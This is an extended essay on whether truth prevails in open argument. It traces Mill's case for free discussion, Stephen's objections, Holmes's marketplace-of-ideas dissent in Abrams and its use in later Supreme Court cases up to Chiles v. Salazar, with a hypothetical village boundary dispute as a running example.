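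Today's agreement that slavery was unjust is weak evidence that it was, because that agreement owes a good deal to British power. Brown thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. But some of the evidence does not depend on who won. Slaves ran away and rebelled when slavery was secure. In 1852, with slavery still legal across the South, Douglass argued that people own their own bodies and that nobody would accept slavery for himself. Those reasons would be just as good if the South had won the war.

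Treating abolition as evidence that justice *tends* to win relies on hindsight, because we chose the example knowing how it ended. If later generations side with the winners in 90 out of 100 moral disputes, whichever side was right, they will count 90 victories for justice, whether justice won 90 times or 10. Brown compares eighteenth-century attitudes to slavery with present attitudes to eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but do anyway. If opponents of eating meat win, their descendants may count this as a victory for justice, but if they lose, hardly anyone will count it as a defeat, even if Brown is right.

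## Mill: truth gains from argument but has no power of its own

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that persecution can defeat truth. He says that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and that persecution crushed it each time. His examples include Savonarola in Florence, the Lollards in England and the Hussites in Bohemia. He calls it "idle sentimentality" to think that truth has some inherent power, which error lacks, to survive prison and burning.

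Mill nevertheless opposed silencing any opinion, even one that only a single person held. He therefore needed a case for free discussion that would hold even if truth often lost. He argued that the silenced opinion may be true, false, or partly true, and that silencing it does harm in each case, so we don't need to know in advance which it is.

Mill also wants people to do more than believe true things. Macleod (2021) explains in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II* that Mill thinks people know a truth only if they know the grounds for it and can answer objections to it. Free discussion may therefore benefit people who are already right. Macleod adds that Mill didn't think free discussion was enough by itself, since people can argue freely for any length of time and still believe falsehoods.

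To illustrate the three cases, suppose a village council has ruled on the boundary between Ward's garden and Pell's, and now fines anyone who disputes the ruling.

### If the silenced opinion is true

In the first case, the council has ruled for the ditch, although the line follows the hedge. The fine stops Ward from saying so, and the village keeps its mistake. If the councillors say they are sure, Mill replies that they are not infallible, and that they have decided the question for everyone else without letting anyone hear the other side. He calls deciding for others in this way an assumption of infallibility. He does not object to their feeling certain, and says he would condemn the same conduct in defence of his own most solemn convictions. He also does not think that honesty protects them from error, since he believes the jurors who condemned Socrates sincerely thought him guilty.

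Mill then raises the objection that governments should be able to suppress opinions they have good reason to think false and harmful, just as they act on other fallible judgments. They have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, and nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight.

Mill answers that presuming an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it, despite having every opportunity to, is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. The council can order a fence built along the ditch and still let Ward say that the order is mistaken.

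Some arithmetic shows why the opportunity matters. Suppose the villagers start out 80 per cent sure that the line follows the hedge, and anyone may try to disprove it. If they are wrong, there is a 70 per cent chance that somebody will prove them wrong within ten years. If they are right, nobody will. After ten years without a disproof, they should be about 93 per cent sure (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3)). But if the council had forbidden anyone to look, they should still be only 80 per cent sure, because nobody could have found a disproof even if they were wrong. Mill makes the same point about Newton's physics, which people could not trust so completely if nobody had been free to question it.

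Mill's argument doesn't require most people to be good judges. On any matter that isn't self-evident, he says, ninety-nine people in a hundred are totally incapable of judging, and the hundredth is capable only by comparison. His father, James Mill, had expected most people to respond to the strongest evidence. Mill relies instead on people's ability to correct their mistakes, which takes experience and discussion, because "very few facts are able to tell their own story". If Ward digs up a stone under the hedge, someone still has to explain why it marks a boundary and not an old well.

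### How truth loses, and how it comes back

Mill calls the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. He reports Samuel Johnson's view that persecution is an ordeal that truth ought to pass through and always passes successfully. Mill thinks that persecution has always succeeded, except where the heretics were too strong a party to be effectively persecuted. It rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire, and would probably have done so in England if Queen Mary had lived longer. In Mill's view, Christianity survived in the Roman Empire only because the persecutions were short and far apart.

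A Catholic reader could reply that the authorities had put down twenty errors before Luther, not twenty truths. Mill was writing in a Protestant country, and his list depends on which side he took to be right. But his main point doesn't depend on that, because he thinks people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough punishment will generally stop either from spreading.

Mill does allow truth one advantage. A true opinion may die out many times, but over the ages people will generally rediscover it, until it reappears when circumstances let it escape persecution and grow too strong to suppress. In the village example, the council can silence Ward and his children, but somebody else can still find the boundary stone under the hedge.

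Suppose somebody rediscovers a suppressed truth every fifty years, with a 5 per cent chance each time that it gains enough support to survive. On average it will need twenty attempts, or a thousand years. If free discussion raises the chance to 50 per cent, it will need two attempts, or a hundred years. In the earlier notation, p(t) and q(t) both approach 1, but p(t) gets there about nine hundred years sooner. So Mill combines the comparative claim with a slow mechanism that works with or without censorship. The mechanism alone would be a poor argument against censors, since they could reply that truth will return anyway. His case against them depends on the centuries lost and on what happens in the meantime to the people who were right.

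The mechanism has two weaknesses. First, people reinvent errors as well as truths, and they may reinvent an attractive error more often than an awkward truth. If somebody reinvents an error every ten years, and it has the same 5 per cent chance of establishing itself each time, it will do so in two hundred years on average. Second, Mill assumes that a truth, once strong enough, will withstand all later attacks, much as Godwin assumed that converts hardly ever lapse.

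The history of antislavery fits the idea of rediscovery fairly well. A few writers called for abolition long before anyone campaigned for it, and each generation saw some of the same evidence in escapes and revolts. Many moral questions have no such visible evidence, so it is less clear what would lead later generations back to the right answer.

Mill thought that England still punished opinions. In 1857 a Cornish court sentenced Thomas Pooley to twenty-one months in prison for offensive words about Christianity, some of which he had written on a gate. The Crown pardoned him that December. But Mill thought that social disapproval did more than the law to keep people quiet, since losing one's livelihood is as bad as prison. Under this pressure, he says, unpopular opinions survive among a few studious people without spreading, and nobody discusses them thoroughly enough to find out which are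 wrong. Abolishing censorship would therefore not be enough to make argument open. If Ward keeps a shop and would lose his customers by disputing the ruling, he may stay silent even if there is no fine.

### If the silenced opinion is false

In the second case, the council has correctly ruled for the hedge and fines Pell for saying otherwise. Forty years later, everyone in the village knows that the line follows the hedge, but nobody remembers that the stone was the reason. When the hedge dies and a new owner replants it a metre to one side, the villagers therefore take the new hedge to be the boundary.

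Mill thinks that when people stop arguing about a doctrine, its believers usually forget the grounds for it and then much of its meaning. "Both teachers and learners go to sleep at their post," he writes, once there is no enemy in the field. His main example is Christianity. Christians say that the poor are blessed and that someone who loses his cloak should hand over his coat as well, but Mill doubts that one in a thousand tests his conduct by such teachings. He thinks the early Christians felt the force of their creed much more strongly because they were still fighting for it.

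Milton had also complained about people who hold true beliefs lazily, and Mill adds that such beliefs are fragile. Censors can seldom keep out every objection, and people who have never had to defend an opinion may give it up at the first plausible argument against it. Protecting a truth from argument can therefore lead people to abandon it later, which is a reason against censorship even for someone who cares only about how many people end up believing the truth.

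Mill's evidence from religion is weaker than he suggests. People may neglect the rule about giving away one's coat because it demands a sacrifice, however often they debate it. Most early Christians had also chosen a dangerous religion, so they were probably more committed than people who inherited a safe one. Mill admits that some truths mean little to us until we experience them, but he thinks we would still understand them better if we had heard informed people argue about them.

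Mill grants that students can learn geometry without hearing anyone deny it, because in mathematics "all the argument is on one side". A proof shows why a theorem is true and leaves no opposing case to answer. In the natural sciences, he says, some other explanation of the same facts is always possible, so to understand why the earth goes round the sun, one has to know why the theory that the sun goes round the earth fails. In morals, politics and religion, he thinks three-quarters of the argument for any disputed opinion consists of dispelling whatever seems to favour a different one. A person who knows only his own side of such a question has no ground for preferring it.

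The difference is demonstrability, the degree to which someone with the right answer can show others that it is right. This is awkward for Mill's case, because hearing both sides is most necessary on questions such as justice, where it is also least likely to produce agreement. He also exaggerates how one-sided mathematics is. By 1859, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai had published geometries without Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, so even geometry had an alternative.

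Mill concludes that when an important truth has no opponents, we should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He takes the phrase from the Catholic Church, which hears everything that can be said against a candidate before declaring him a saint. He also admires Cicero, who studied his opponent's case at least as hard as his own. Mill regrets that modern education has no equivalent of Socrates' questioning or of the medieval disputations, in which students had to defend a position and refute the opposite one. He thinks the disputations were much worse than Socrates' questioning because they took their premises from authority.

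Mill also says that we must hear arguments from people who really believe them, so imaginary opponents are only a substitute. A schoolteacher could ask half the class to argue for the ditch, and the other half would then have to learn about the stone, but no pupil would know what Pell's grandfather had told him about an old fence. The exercise therefore helps people learn why a belief is true more than it helps them discover that it is false.

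### If each side has part of the truth

Mill thinks the third case is the most common. Suppose the deed puts the line at the hedge, but Pell's family has planted and tended fruit trees on the strip for thirty years. Ward owns the strip, as he says, and Pell is also right that he shouldn't lose thirty years of work for nothing. If the council lets only Ward speak, Pell loses his trees without compensation, whereas after hearing both men it may give Ward the land and make him pay for the trees.

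Mill's historical example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when most educated people in the eighteenth century admired it. Mill thinks they were nearer the truth, but that Rousseau saw things they had missed, such as the value of a simple life and the harm of polite society's hypocrisy. Mill says politics similarly needs both a party of order and a party of progress, because each keeps the other reasonable.

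In this case, the whole truth wins only if somebody combines the two opinions. If the truth about some question has ten parts, and the accepted opinion contains six of them and its critics have the other four, then an outright win for the critics leaves people with four parts instead of six. Mill admits that progress usually just substitutes one incomplete truth for another, although the new one may be what people need more at the time. He says that few people can combine opinions well, so this has to happen through a struggle between opponents who each see only their own part.

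On the great open questions, such as democracy against aristocracy or property against equality, Mill therefore wants people to encourage whichever opinion is in the minority at the time. He thinks it represents the interests society is neglecting. He also wants both sides to have equal talent and energy behind them, which is close to the equal skill his father required. If one side has much better advocates, people may hear both and still miss most of the truth they had been neglecting.

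Mill gives no way of telling in advance whether an unpopular opinion contains part of the truth or is simply wrong. His case for letting people express it doesn't require one, but we need one to decide what to do after we have heard it. A habit of looking for truth on both sides can lead to bad compromises, such as the unpaid apprenticeships that followed British emancipation, which were unjust even though they gave something to each side.

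### What free discussion does to partisans

Mill expects argument to benefit listeners who haven't taken a side, rather than to bring opponents together. He says the freest discussion often makes sectarian feeling worse, because people reject a truth more violently when it comes from someone they regard as an enemy.

Suppose that in a village of 100 people, 35 firmly support Ward, 35 firmly support Pell and 30 are undecided. After a public argument, both groups of supporters are angrier and more certain, but 20 of the undecided people side with Ward and 10 with Pell. Ward, who is right, now leads 55 to 45, although neither he nor Pell has converted any opponents. If Pell had started with 50 firm supporters and Ward with 20, the same argument would have left Ward behind 60 to 40. The result depends on how many people are still open to persuasion when the argument starts.

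Mill's bystander also has to be able to judge, and Mill had said that ninety-nine people in a hundred could not. He thinks advocates help, because hardly anyone can judge fairly between two sides when only one has an advocate. Each side therefore needs somebody who will argue for it well enough to get a hearing. He says there is always hope when people have to listen to both sides, but errors harden into prejudices when they listen to only one.

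Many earlier defenders of a free press had been more optimistic. In the early nineteenth century, James Mill and others believed that open argument makes a society more peaceful, a view one historian has called the "pacific theory" of free discussion. They drew partly on new ideas about economic markets and the role of public opinion in modern politics. John Stuart Mill rejected this theory because he doubted it was true and thought it was too weak a moral basis for a lasting commitment to free discussion. People who allow free speech because they expect it to keep everyone calm have a reason to withdraw it as soon as it makes some of them angry.

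Mill also noticed that people who hold the majority opinion can call dissenters wicked with little harm to themselves, while dissenters who insult the majority only damage their own cause. He wanted public opinion, not the law, to condemn unfair argument on either side. Turner (2021), in *Introduction: Updating Mill on Free Speech*, infers that Mill would have taken seriously evidence that free discussion drowns out less powerful people, because he valued discussion for what people learn from one another.

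### Stephen and the need for settled beliefs

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer, admired *On Liberty* when it first appeared. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), he later spent two and a half years as a senior legal official in the government of India. He came home worried about the spread of democracy and attacked Mill in a series of newspaper articles, which he made into the book *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). In it, he denied that freedom of thought tends to lead people towards the truth. Mill thought that it helped, though he had never said that it was enough.

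Stephen's deeper disagreement with Mill was about force, which he thought social order depended on. He counted moral pressure as a kind of force, and argued that fear of the neighbours' disapproval stops far more people from doing far more things than the criminal law does. He expected most people to sink into idleness without such restraint. He said that asking how free people should be without asking what the freedom is for was like choosing the size of a hole in a water pipe without considering what the water is for.

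Mill and Stephen both thought social pressure worked. Mill feared it because it can suppress truth as easily as error, and Stephen valued it because he thought people needed settled moral and religious beliefs to behave well. On Stephen's view, a belief might deserve protection because it is useful, whether or not anyone can prove it.

Mill had already replied to this argument in 1859. He argued that the usefulness of a belief is as open to dispute as its truth, so a censor who protects useful beliefs still claims to be infallible about their usefulness. His example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and philosopher, whom Mill considered the best and most enlightened man of his time. Marcus thought that belief in the Roman gods held society together and couldn't see what would replace it, so he authorised the persecution of Christians. Mill says that nobody should punish opinions for being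 dangerous unless he thinks himself wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

This is an effective reply to a Christian, who has to agree that the emperor was mistaken. But it doesn't show that societies can do without shared beliefs, and Stephen could say that Marcus only defended the wrong ones. Britons have argued openly against Christianity for generations since Mill wrote, and the country hasn't fallen apart. That is some evidence against the fear, although other shared beliefs may have taken religion's place.

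Stephen also attacked the argument from infallibility. He said there are good reasons not to ban people from denying that London Bridge exists, but surely one of them isn't that whoever imposed the ban would be claiming to be infallible. We can be certain enough of some things without thinking we can never be wrong.

He was right that censors need not assume they are infallible. Suppose the council is 99 per cent sure that Pell is wrong. Let H be the harm his opinion will do if it is false and spreads, and L the loss to the village if it is true and nobody hears it. A council that considers only H and L would silence him whenever 0.99 × H is greater than 0.01 × L, that is, whenever L is less than 99 times H. It can make this calculation while admitting that it may be wrong.

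Mill's argument still gives the council reasons to think again. The sum leaves out the harm in his second and third cases, where silencing Pell can do damage even if he is wrong or only partly right. The council's confidence also depends on people having been free to challenge the ruling. If it bans discussion after many years of open argument, it keeps the confidence it has already earned, but it may never hear about later evidence. On Turner's reading of the phrase, censors assume infallibility by treating their judgment as superior to that of everyone who might reconsider the question in future. Future villagers may know more than the council does, which gives it a strong reason to leave the question open even when it is nearly certain.

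The critic John Morley argued in *On Compromise* that believing oneself infallible doesn't necessarily lead to intolerance. This is compatible with Mill's view, since Mill objected to stopping others from hearing the other side, not to feeling certain. According to Blackwell's, Stephen revised his book in 1874 partly to answer Morley's criticisms.

### The cost of keeping questions open

Mill thinks humanity can benefit from settling questions. He raises and rejects the objection that this would be impossible if people understood a truth only while somebody disputed it. He expects the number of undisputed truths to grow as people improve, and says that we can almost measure human well-being by how many important truths nobody contests any more. He thinks the benefit of agreement outweighs the loss of opponents, but the loss is still real, so he wants teachers to find a substitute for them.

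Mill describes our best-supported beliefs as having only "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Keeping the invitation open takes little work if nobody accepts it. The village needn't hold a new hearing every spring because Pell is still complaining, as long as he may keep complaining and someone will look at any new evidence.

Debate is a much greater burden on people when the question is about them, as it was when Douglass refused to debate whether slavery was wrong. Mill counts what the audience gains from hearing both sides, but he says little about how such a debate harms the people whose standing is in question. His argument shows that the law should let a slaveholder speak, but it is much less convincing as a reason for Douglass to have debated him.

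### Whether Mill had a market theory

Scholars disagree about how far Mill's defence of free discussion depends on discussion helping people find the truth. Macleod thinks chapter 2 sets out rules for one activity, discussion, which aims at knowledge. Other goods can sometimes outweigh knowledge. In 1834, for example, Mill said the press should not be free to publish even true accusations about people's private lives. On this reading, the chapter's argument would fail if discussion didn't help people know the truth.

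Miller, in *The Place of “The Liberty of Thought and Discussion” in On Liberty*, thinks chapter 2 begins Mill's case for his general principle that society may interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. As Turner explains, Miller argues that discussion usually poses no such risk. If so, Mill could defend most free speech even if truth gained nothing from it. The chapter itself favours Macleod, since nearly all of it is about how silencing opinions affects what people know, and Mill doesn't argue there that speech is harmless.

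Niesen argues that Mill protected opinions absolutely but left room for the law to restrict statements of fact, especially false ones. On that reading, Pell would have an absolute right to say that taking his strip is unjust, but perhaps not to say that the line follows the ditch. This fits Mill's willingness to punish some libels, but it is harder to reconcile with his examples from physics and astronomy, where he wants people to be free to challenge even well-established theories. Macleod thinks that the chapter covers claims about right and wrong, because Mill believed that people could support them with evidence and argument. Mill's case is therefore meant to apply to justice as well as to facts.

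Many readers have credited Mill with the view that truth always triumphs, which he called a pleasant falsehood. Brietzke (1997), in *How and Why the Marketplace of Ideas Fails*, cites a 1980 law review article that attributes to both Milton and Mill the belief that the good and the true must always triumph. According to *Marketplace of Ideas*, people think the comparison between free speech and market competition began with *On Liberty*.

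The philosopher Jill Gordon disputed this in a 1997 article, which Mises Wire cites. She argued that Mill, who never used the phrase "marketplace of ideas", did not hold the theory either. A market rewards whatever people already want, while Mill asked them to encourage unpopular opinions. Gordon is right, and the rest of the chapter supports her. Mill didn't take an opinion's success as evidence that it was true, since he thought persecution and social pressure could make almost any opinion succeed. He also thought people needed to hear false opinions even after rejecting them, whereas shops can stop stocking products that nobody buys. If an important truth had no opponents left, he wanted teachers to invent some.

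## Holmes and the marketplace of ideas in American law

Early in 1919, Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, re-read *On Liberty*. In March he wrote three unanimous opinions upholding the convictions of people who had opposed America's part in the First World War. One of them, Charles Schenck, had distributed a circular that called conscription unconstitutional and asked readers to petition against it. Holmes held that the government could punish words that created a "clear and present danger" of harms Congress had the power to prevent. But that November, in *Abrams v. United States*, he dissented, voting to free five people convicted under much the same law. Ten Cate (2010), in *Speech, Truth, and Freedom*, credits this dissent with introducing to American constitutional law the idea that even hateful opinions deserve protection because they help in the pursuit of truth.

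### The leaflets

Jacob Abrams and the other defendants were Russian immigrants, most of them anarchists. In August 1918 they printed five thousand leaflets in English and Yiddish in a New York basement and threw some from a window. President Wilson had sent troops to Russia, and the leaflets called him a coward and a hypocrite for it. The Yiddish leaflet told munitions workers that their bullets would kill not only Germans but also people fighting for freedom in Russia, and called for a general strike. According to Teaching American History's *Abrams v. United States*, Justice John Clarke, writing for seven of the nine justices, said that the defendants' plain purpose was to defeat the government's war plans. The defendants faced up to twenty years in prison.

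Holmes thought nobody could suppose that a "silly leaflet by an unknown man" would hinder the war. He also imagined a patriot who argues that the country is making too many cannon of a certain kind. If people listened and the army then ran short, nobody would call the patriot a criminal. These points were enough to decide the case, but Holmes added a theory of truth in a long final paragraph. Blocher's *The Road I Can't Help Travelling* recounts that three of his colleagues came to his house to ask him not to publish the dissent, and that his wife took their side.

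### The argument, sentence by sentence

Holmes begins with the case for censorship, writing that persecuting people for their opinions seems to him "perfectly logical". Anyone who is sure of his premises and his power, and who wants a result with all his heart, will naturally put his wishes into law and sweep away opposition. Someone who lets opponents speak, Holmes continues, may think their speech has no effect, as when a man says he has squared the circle. Or he may not care much about the result, or may doubt his power or his premises.

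Doubting one's premises resembles Mill's reason for tolerance, which Holmes had recently rejected. When the judge Learned Hand urged him to be tolerant because any of our beliefs might be wrong, Holmes answered that someone who cared enough to stop a speaker would not be deterred by the possibility of error, which "is the condition of every act". Holmes therefore needed a better reason than fallibility in his dissent.

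Holmes says that when men realise that "time has upset many fighting faiths", they may come to trust free trade in ideas even more than the foundations of their own conduct. It can be reasonable to trust a method of correction more than any belief it might correct. Someone with a hundred unrelated beliefs, each 95 per cent likely to be true, should expect about five to be false and can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one is. But this supports open argument only if argument removes more errors than it introduces, and the overturning of past faiths doesn't show that it does.

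Holmes's sentence makes claims of different strengths. He first says that free trade in ideas reaches the ultimate good "better", presumably than persecution does. He then makes the stronger claim that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market", which ranks the market above every other test. He ends by saying that truth is the only ground on which people can safely carry out their wishes. Blasi (1997), in *Reading Holmes through the Lens of Schauer*, points out that this makes truth a means of getting what we want, whatever that is. Blasi takes "safely" to express a fear of rulers who override people's wishes in the name of some truth that nobody was free to contest. Holmes may also have meant simply that plans based on false beliefs tend to fail.

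Holmes continues, "That at any rate is the theory of our Constitution." This wording leaves open whether the theory is correct. He calls it an experiment, "as all life is an experiment", so it could fail. He adds that we constantly have to bet our salvation on prophecies based on imperfect knowledge.

Holmes then states his rule, that we should be "eternally vigilant" against attempts to silence even opinions that we loathe and think deadly, unless they threaten the law's purposes so immediately that only an immediate check can save the country. He rejects the government's argument that the First Amendment left in force the old English crime of seditious libel, which covered even true criticism of the government. He points out that the United States had repaid fines it imposed under a similar law of 1798. Finally, he says he is speaking only of opinions and exhortations, which leaves open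 how far the law should protect false statements of fact.

### What "the best test of truth" means

A test ordinarily detects something that would exist without it. If Holmes used the word in this sense, then truth does not depend on the market, and an idea's success there is evidence that it is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how often false ideas succeed. Suppose the public accepts 60 per cent of true ideas and 40 per cent of false ones. If 20 ideas in 100 are true, it will accept 12 true ideas and 32 false ones, so nearly three in four accepted ideas will be false. The market could still be the best test if all the others were worse.

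But Holmes's other writings suggest he meant something different. In a 1901 letter he wrote that by truth he meant only "the road I can't help travelling". In a 1918 essay he recalled saying, when he was young, that truth was the majority vote of the nation that could lick all the others. He thought this partly correct, because we test truth against a present or imagined future majority that agrees with us. Ten Cate concludes that "truth" in the dissent is best understood as the outcome of a battle for dominance between supporters of different ideas. She thinks Holmes believed in an external reality but did not think people could understand it, whereas Mill thought discussion could uncover truths that hold whatever anyone believes.

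If truth is whatever survives competition, then "truth survives competition" is true by definition. Likewise, if a lottery decides what is just, the just side always wins. Under this definition, if the village accepts Pell's story about the ditch, the ditch is the true boundary, so p(t) in the earlier notation is always 1. This also removes the reason to prefer open argument, because a censor can define truth as whatever survives censorship, which makes q(t) 1 as well.

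Defining truth as what prevails fits parts of Holmes's paragraph badly. By that definition, the faiths that time upset were true while they lasted, and their believers made no mistake that we could learn from. Holmes's example of squaring the circle doesn't fit either, because Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can do it with a ruler and compass, and this would still be true if everyone came to believe otherwise.

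Blasi offers a more defensible version, in which the market is "the most viable alternative to authoritative decree". This comparative claim about who should decide is much weaker than what later judges took from the dissent.

Blocher asks how ideas can compete if people can't help what they believe. Holmes thought that nobody could argue a man into liking a glass of beer, and that people who disagree deeply enough try to kill each other. One answer is that a society can change its opinion without any individual doing so. Suppose 30 per cent of villagers believe in the hedge, nobody changes their mind, and a fifth of the adults die or leave each decade. If 70 per cent of the young people who replace them believe in the hedge, its supporters will be a majority after four decades. Truth could win this way even if nobody who held the false view gave it up, but only if newcomers are more open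 to the truth than their elders were.

Holmes did change his mind, though mostly through letters and talks with friends such as Hand and the political theorist Harold Laski, who had worked hard to persuade him. He was reluctant to admit it. In *Abrams* he said he had never seen any reason to doubt his decisions in March, and he came closest to a confession in a later letter, where he wrote of an older case, "I simply was ignorant."

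### Brandeis sets a deadline

Justice Louis Brandeis had joined Holmes in *Abrams*, and Holmes joined Brandeis's opinion in *Whitney v. California* (1927), which relied on discussion in a different way. Dorf on Law (2013) contrasts the struggle for survival that appealed to Holmes with the deliberation about a common good that appealed to Brandeis.

According to Teaching American History's *Whitney v. California*, California had convicted Charlotte Anita Whitney of helping to found the Communist Labor Party of California, although she had voted against a radical platform at a socialist convention. The law made it a crime to organise a group that advocated unlawful force as a means of political change. Brandeis voted to uphold the conviction because Whitney had not argued in the state courts that there was no emergency. But he used his opinion to define an emergency, writing that "if there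 be time" to expose falsehoods through discussion and to avert the evil by education, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence".

Brandeis asks whether there is time for a full discussion before somebody acts on a false opinion, and lets the state intervene if there isn't. The claim that truth is guaranteed to win in the long run is no help if somebody will act within an hour. Mill's example of the corn dealer and the angry crowd rests on the same idea, but Brandeis made it a general limit on government.

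Suppose Pell urges the neighbours to tear out the hedge. The council may stop him if the neighbours mean to do it tonight, but not if they are waiting until spring, because Ward then has six months to show them the deed. Whether there is time to reply can be checked before anyone knows who has won, unlike Godwin's condition that truth be "adequately communicated".

The rule works well only if p(t) rises during those months. If 30 of 100 neighbours believe Ward tonight and 80 will by spring, waiting is wise. If Pell's story is more attractive and Ward has lost the deed, the number may still be 30 in spring or may have fallen to 20. Brandeis said only that discussion "ordinarily" gives adequate protection, and he did not expect time alone to be enough. He called an inert people the greatest menace to freedom and called public discussion a political duty. He therefore claimed that truth usually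 does well enough when citizens have time for discussion and use it.

Brandeis also required the threatened harm to be serious. In his example, a state could not make it a felony to join a society teaching that walkers have a moral right to cross unfenced wasteland, even if someone was about to trespass as a result. So he would protect some speech that is about to cause harm, even with no time for a reply. His reason, that silencing the speech would do more harm than allowing it, doesn't depend on truth winning.

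*Whitney v. California*, from Milestone Documents, notes that California's governor referred to Brandeis's opinion when he pardoned Whitney. The Court made the substance of the opinion law in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969. Since then, according to the National Constitution Center, the government has generally been able to restrict speech only if it is directed to causing immediate lawless action and likely to do so.

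### How the phrase entered the opinions

Holmes wrote of free trade in ideas and the competition of the market, but he never used the phrase "marketplace of ideas". Justice William O. Douglas introduced a version of it to the Court's opinions in *United States v. Rumely* (1953). Edward Rumely, who ran a conservative publishing group, had refused to tell a congressional committee who was buying its political books in bulk. Douglas wrote that such a publisher, like any other, "bids for the minds of men in the market place of ideas". He was defending a seller's right to compete without identifying his customers, and did not address whether the best books would succeed.

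Justice William Brennan extended the marketplace metaphor to buyers in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law told the Post Office to hold foreign mail it judged to be communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck the law down, and Brennan wrote that a marketplace with "only sellers and no buyers" would be barren. On this view the First Amendment protects the people who judge an argument as well as those who make it, since Orr cannot weigh Ward's case if the council intercepts Ward's letters.

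Brennan had already relied on older writers in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that contained several errors, such as saying that the police had arrested King seven times instead of four. An Alabama jury awarded half a million dollars for libel to a city commissioner whom the advertisement had not named. The Supreme Court reversed the award and held that public officials cannot win such a case unless the speaker knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

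In a footnote, Brennan said that even a false statement may contribute to public debate, because truth becomes clearer when it collides with error. He quoted Mill and also cited the page of *Areopagitica* on which truth and falsehood grapple. The two sources disagree, since Milton asks there who ever saw truth lose a free encounter, and Mill thought that people had seen it lose many times. Mill was also writing mainly about opinions that people sincerely defend. It is hard to see how reading that King was arrested seven times helps anyone understand his four actual arrests. Brennan's other argument is stronger and doesn't require truth to win. People who argue about public affairs will make mistakes, and if every mistake could cost them half a million dollars, they will keep quiet about things that are true.

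In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court used the marketplace comparison to allow government interference, which judges had until then used it to prevent. A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. Federal rules required the station to give it, and the Court upheld the rules. Justice Byron White wrote that the First Amendment exists to preserve a marketplace in which truth will ultimately prevail, and not to allow anyone to monopolise it, whether the government or a private licensee. More people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so a station owner could keep the other side off the air.

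White's conclusion follows if truth wins only when both sides can speak. If Pell owns the only meeting hall in the village, a rule that he must let Ward answer him makes the argument more open. But whoever enforces the rule may favour their friends. In *Holmes and the Marketplace of Ideas*, Blasi (2005) complains that the ideal of a well-functioning market in ideas has led to "distracting and dangerous" proposals for redistributing the power to communicate. In 1974 the Court refused to let Florida impose a similar right of reply on newspapers, and in 1987 federal regulators dropped the wider requirement that broadcasters cover both sides of public issues.

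*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) extended the argument to deliberate lies. Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, said at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. He had never served in the military, and a federal law made the lie a crime. Six justices found the law unconstitutional. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, quoted Holmes on the best test of truth and said the remedy for false speech is true speech. He noted that people had already exposed and ridiculed Alvarez, and suggested that the government could put a list of medal winners online. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed only with the result, thought false statements of fact were less likely than true ones to contribute anything valuable to the marketplace. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought lies like this one had no value in themselves.

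Kennedy's remedy suits this lie unusually well because the government knows who won the medal, so checking a list settles the question. The case shows that truth can win when it is easy to demonstrate and people bother to check, but it is little evidence about lies that nobody can refute so quickly.

### Both sides appeal to the market

Schroeder (2022) argues that marketplace theory has never had a single meaning, and the Court's recent cases support this. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), six justices held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the government may not interfere with an "uninhibited marketplace of ideas". The phrase comes from *Red Lion*, where the Court used it to justify making a station carry a message it didn't want. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered for the three dissenters that Colorado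 was regulating a business's refusal to serve customers, not its ideas.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large social media companies could remove or rank posts. Texas said it was protecting the free exchange of ideas, much as White had said of the rules for broadcasters. Justice Elena Kagan replied that a government cannot justify such a law by an interest in "improving, or better balancing, the marketplace of ideas" (quoted in National Review). The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. Kagan's argument relies on the view that a state is not entitled to correct the companies' feeds, whether or not those feeds favour truth. That view is closer to Blasi's Holmes than to White.

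In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about how far the marketplace of ideas extends. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support identity exploration or gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who used only conversation, challenged the law. Eight justices held that the law, as applied to her, favoured one viewpoint, and that the lower courts had not examined it strictly enough. Gorsuch wrote that the First Amendment reflects faith in the marketplace as "the best means for discovering truth". He pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952, and said that Colorado's reasoning would have allowed a state at that time to forbid counsellors to affirm their gay clients. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, agreed that a law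 favouring one side skews the market, and said that a law with the opposite bias would be just as suspect.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting alone, also accepted the principle of a marketplace of ideas and cited Holmes for it. But she thought it belonged in the journals and lectures where medical professionals argue with one another, and that a patient receiving treatment is entitled to "competence, not debate". In her view, patients cannot work through the medical literature and judge treatments for themselves. She noted that Chiles remained free to criticise the law and defend the therapy in public.

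Gorsuch's example is a good reason to keep professional debate open, since the experts of 1952 were wrong and later experts corrected them. But it doesn't show that a counselling session helps anyone find the truth. A session has one expert speaker and no opponent, and the person judging what is said is a young client who came for help. It therefore meets few of the conditions under which anyone from Aristotle to Brandeis expected truth to prevail. Gorsuch also relied on each person's right to think and speak freely, which applies whichever side wins the argument.

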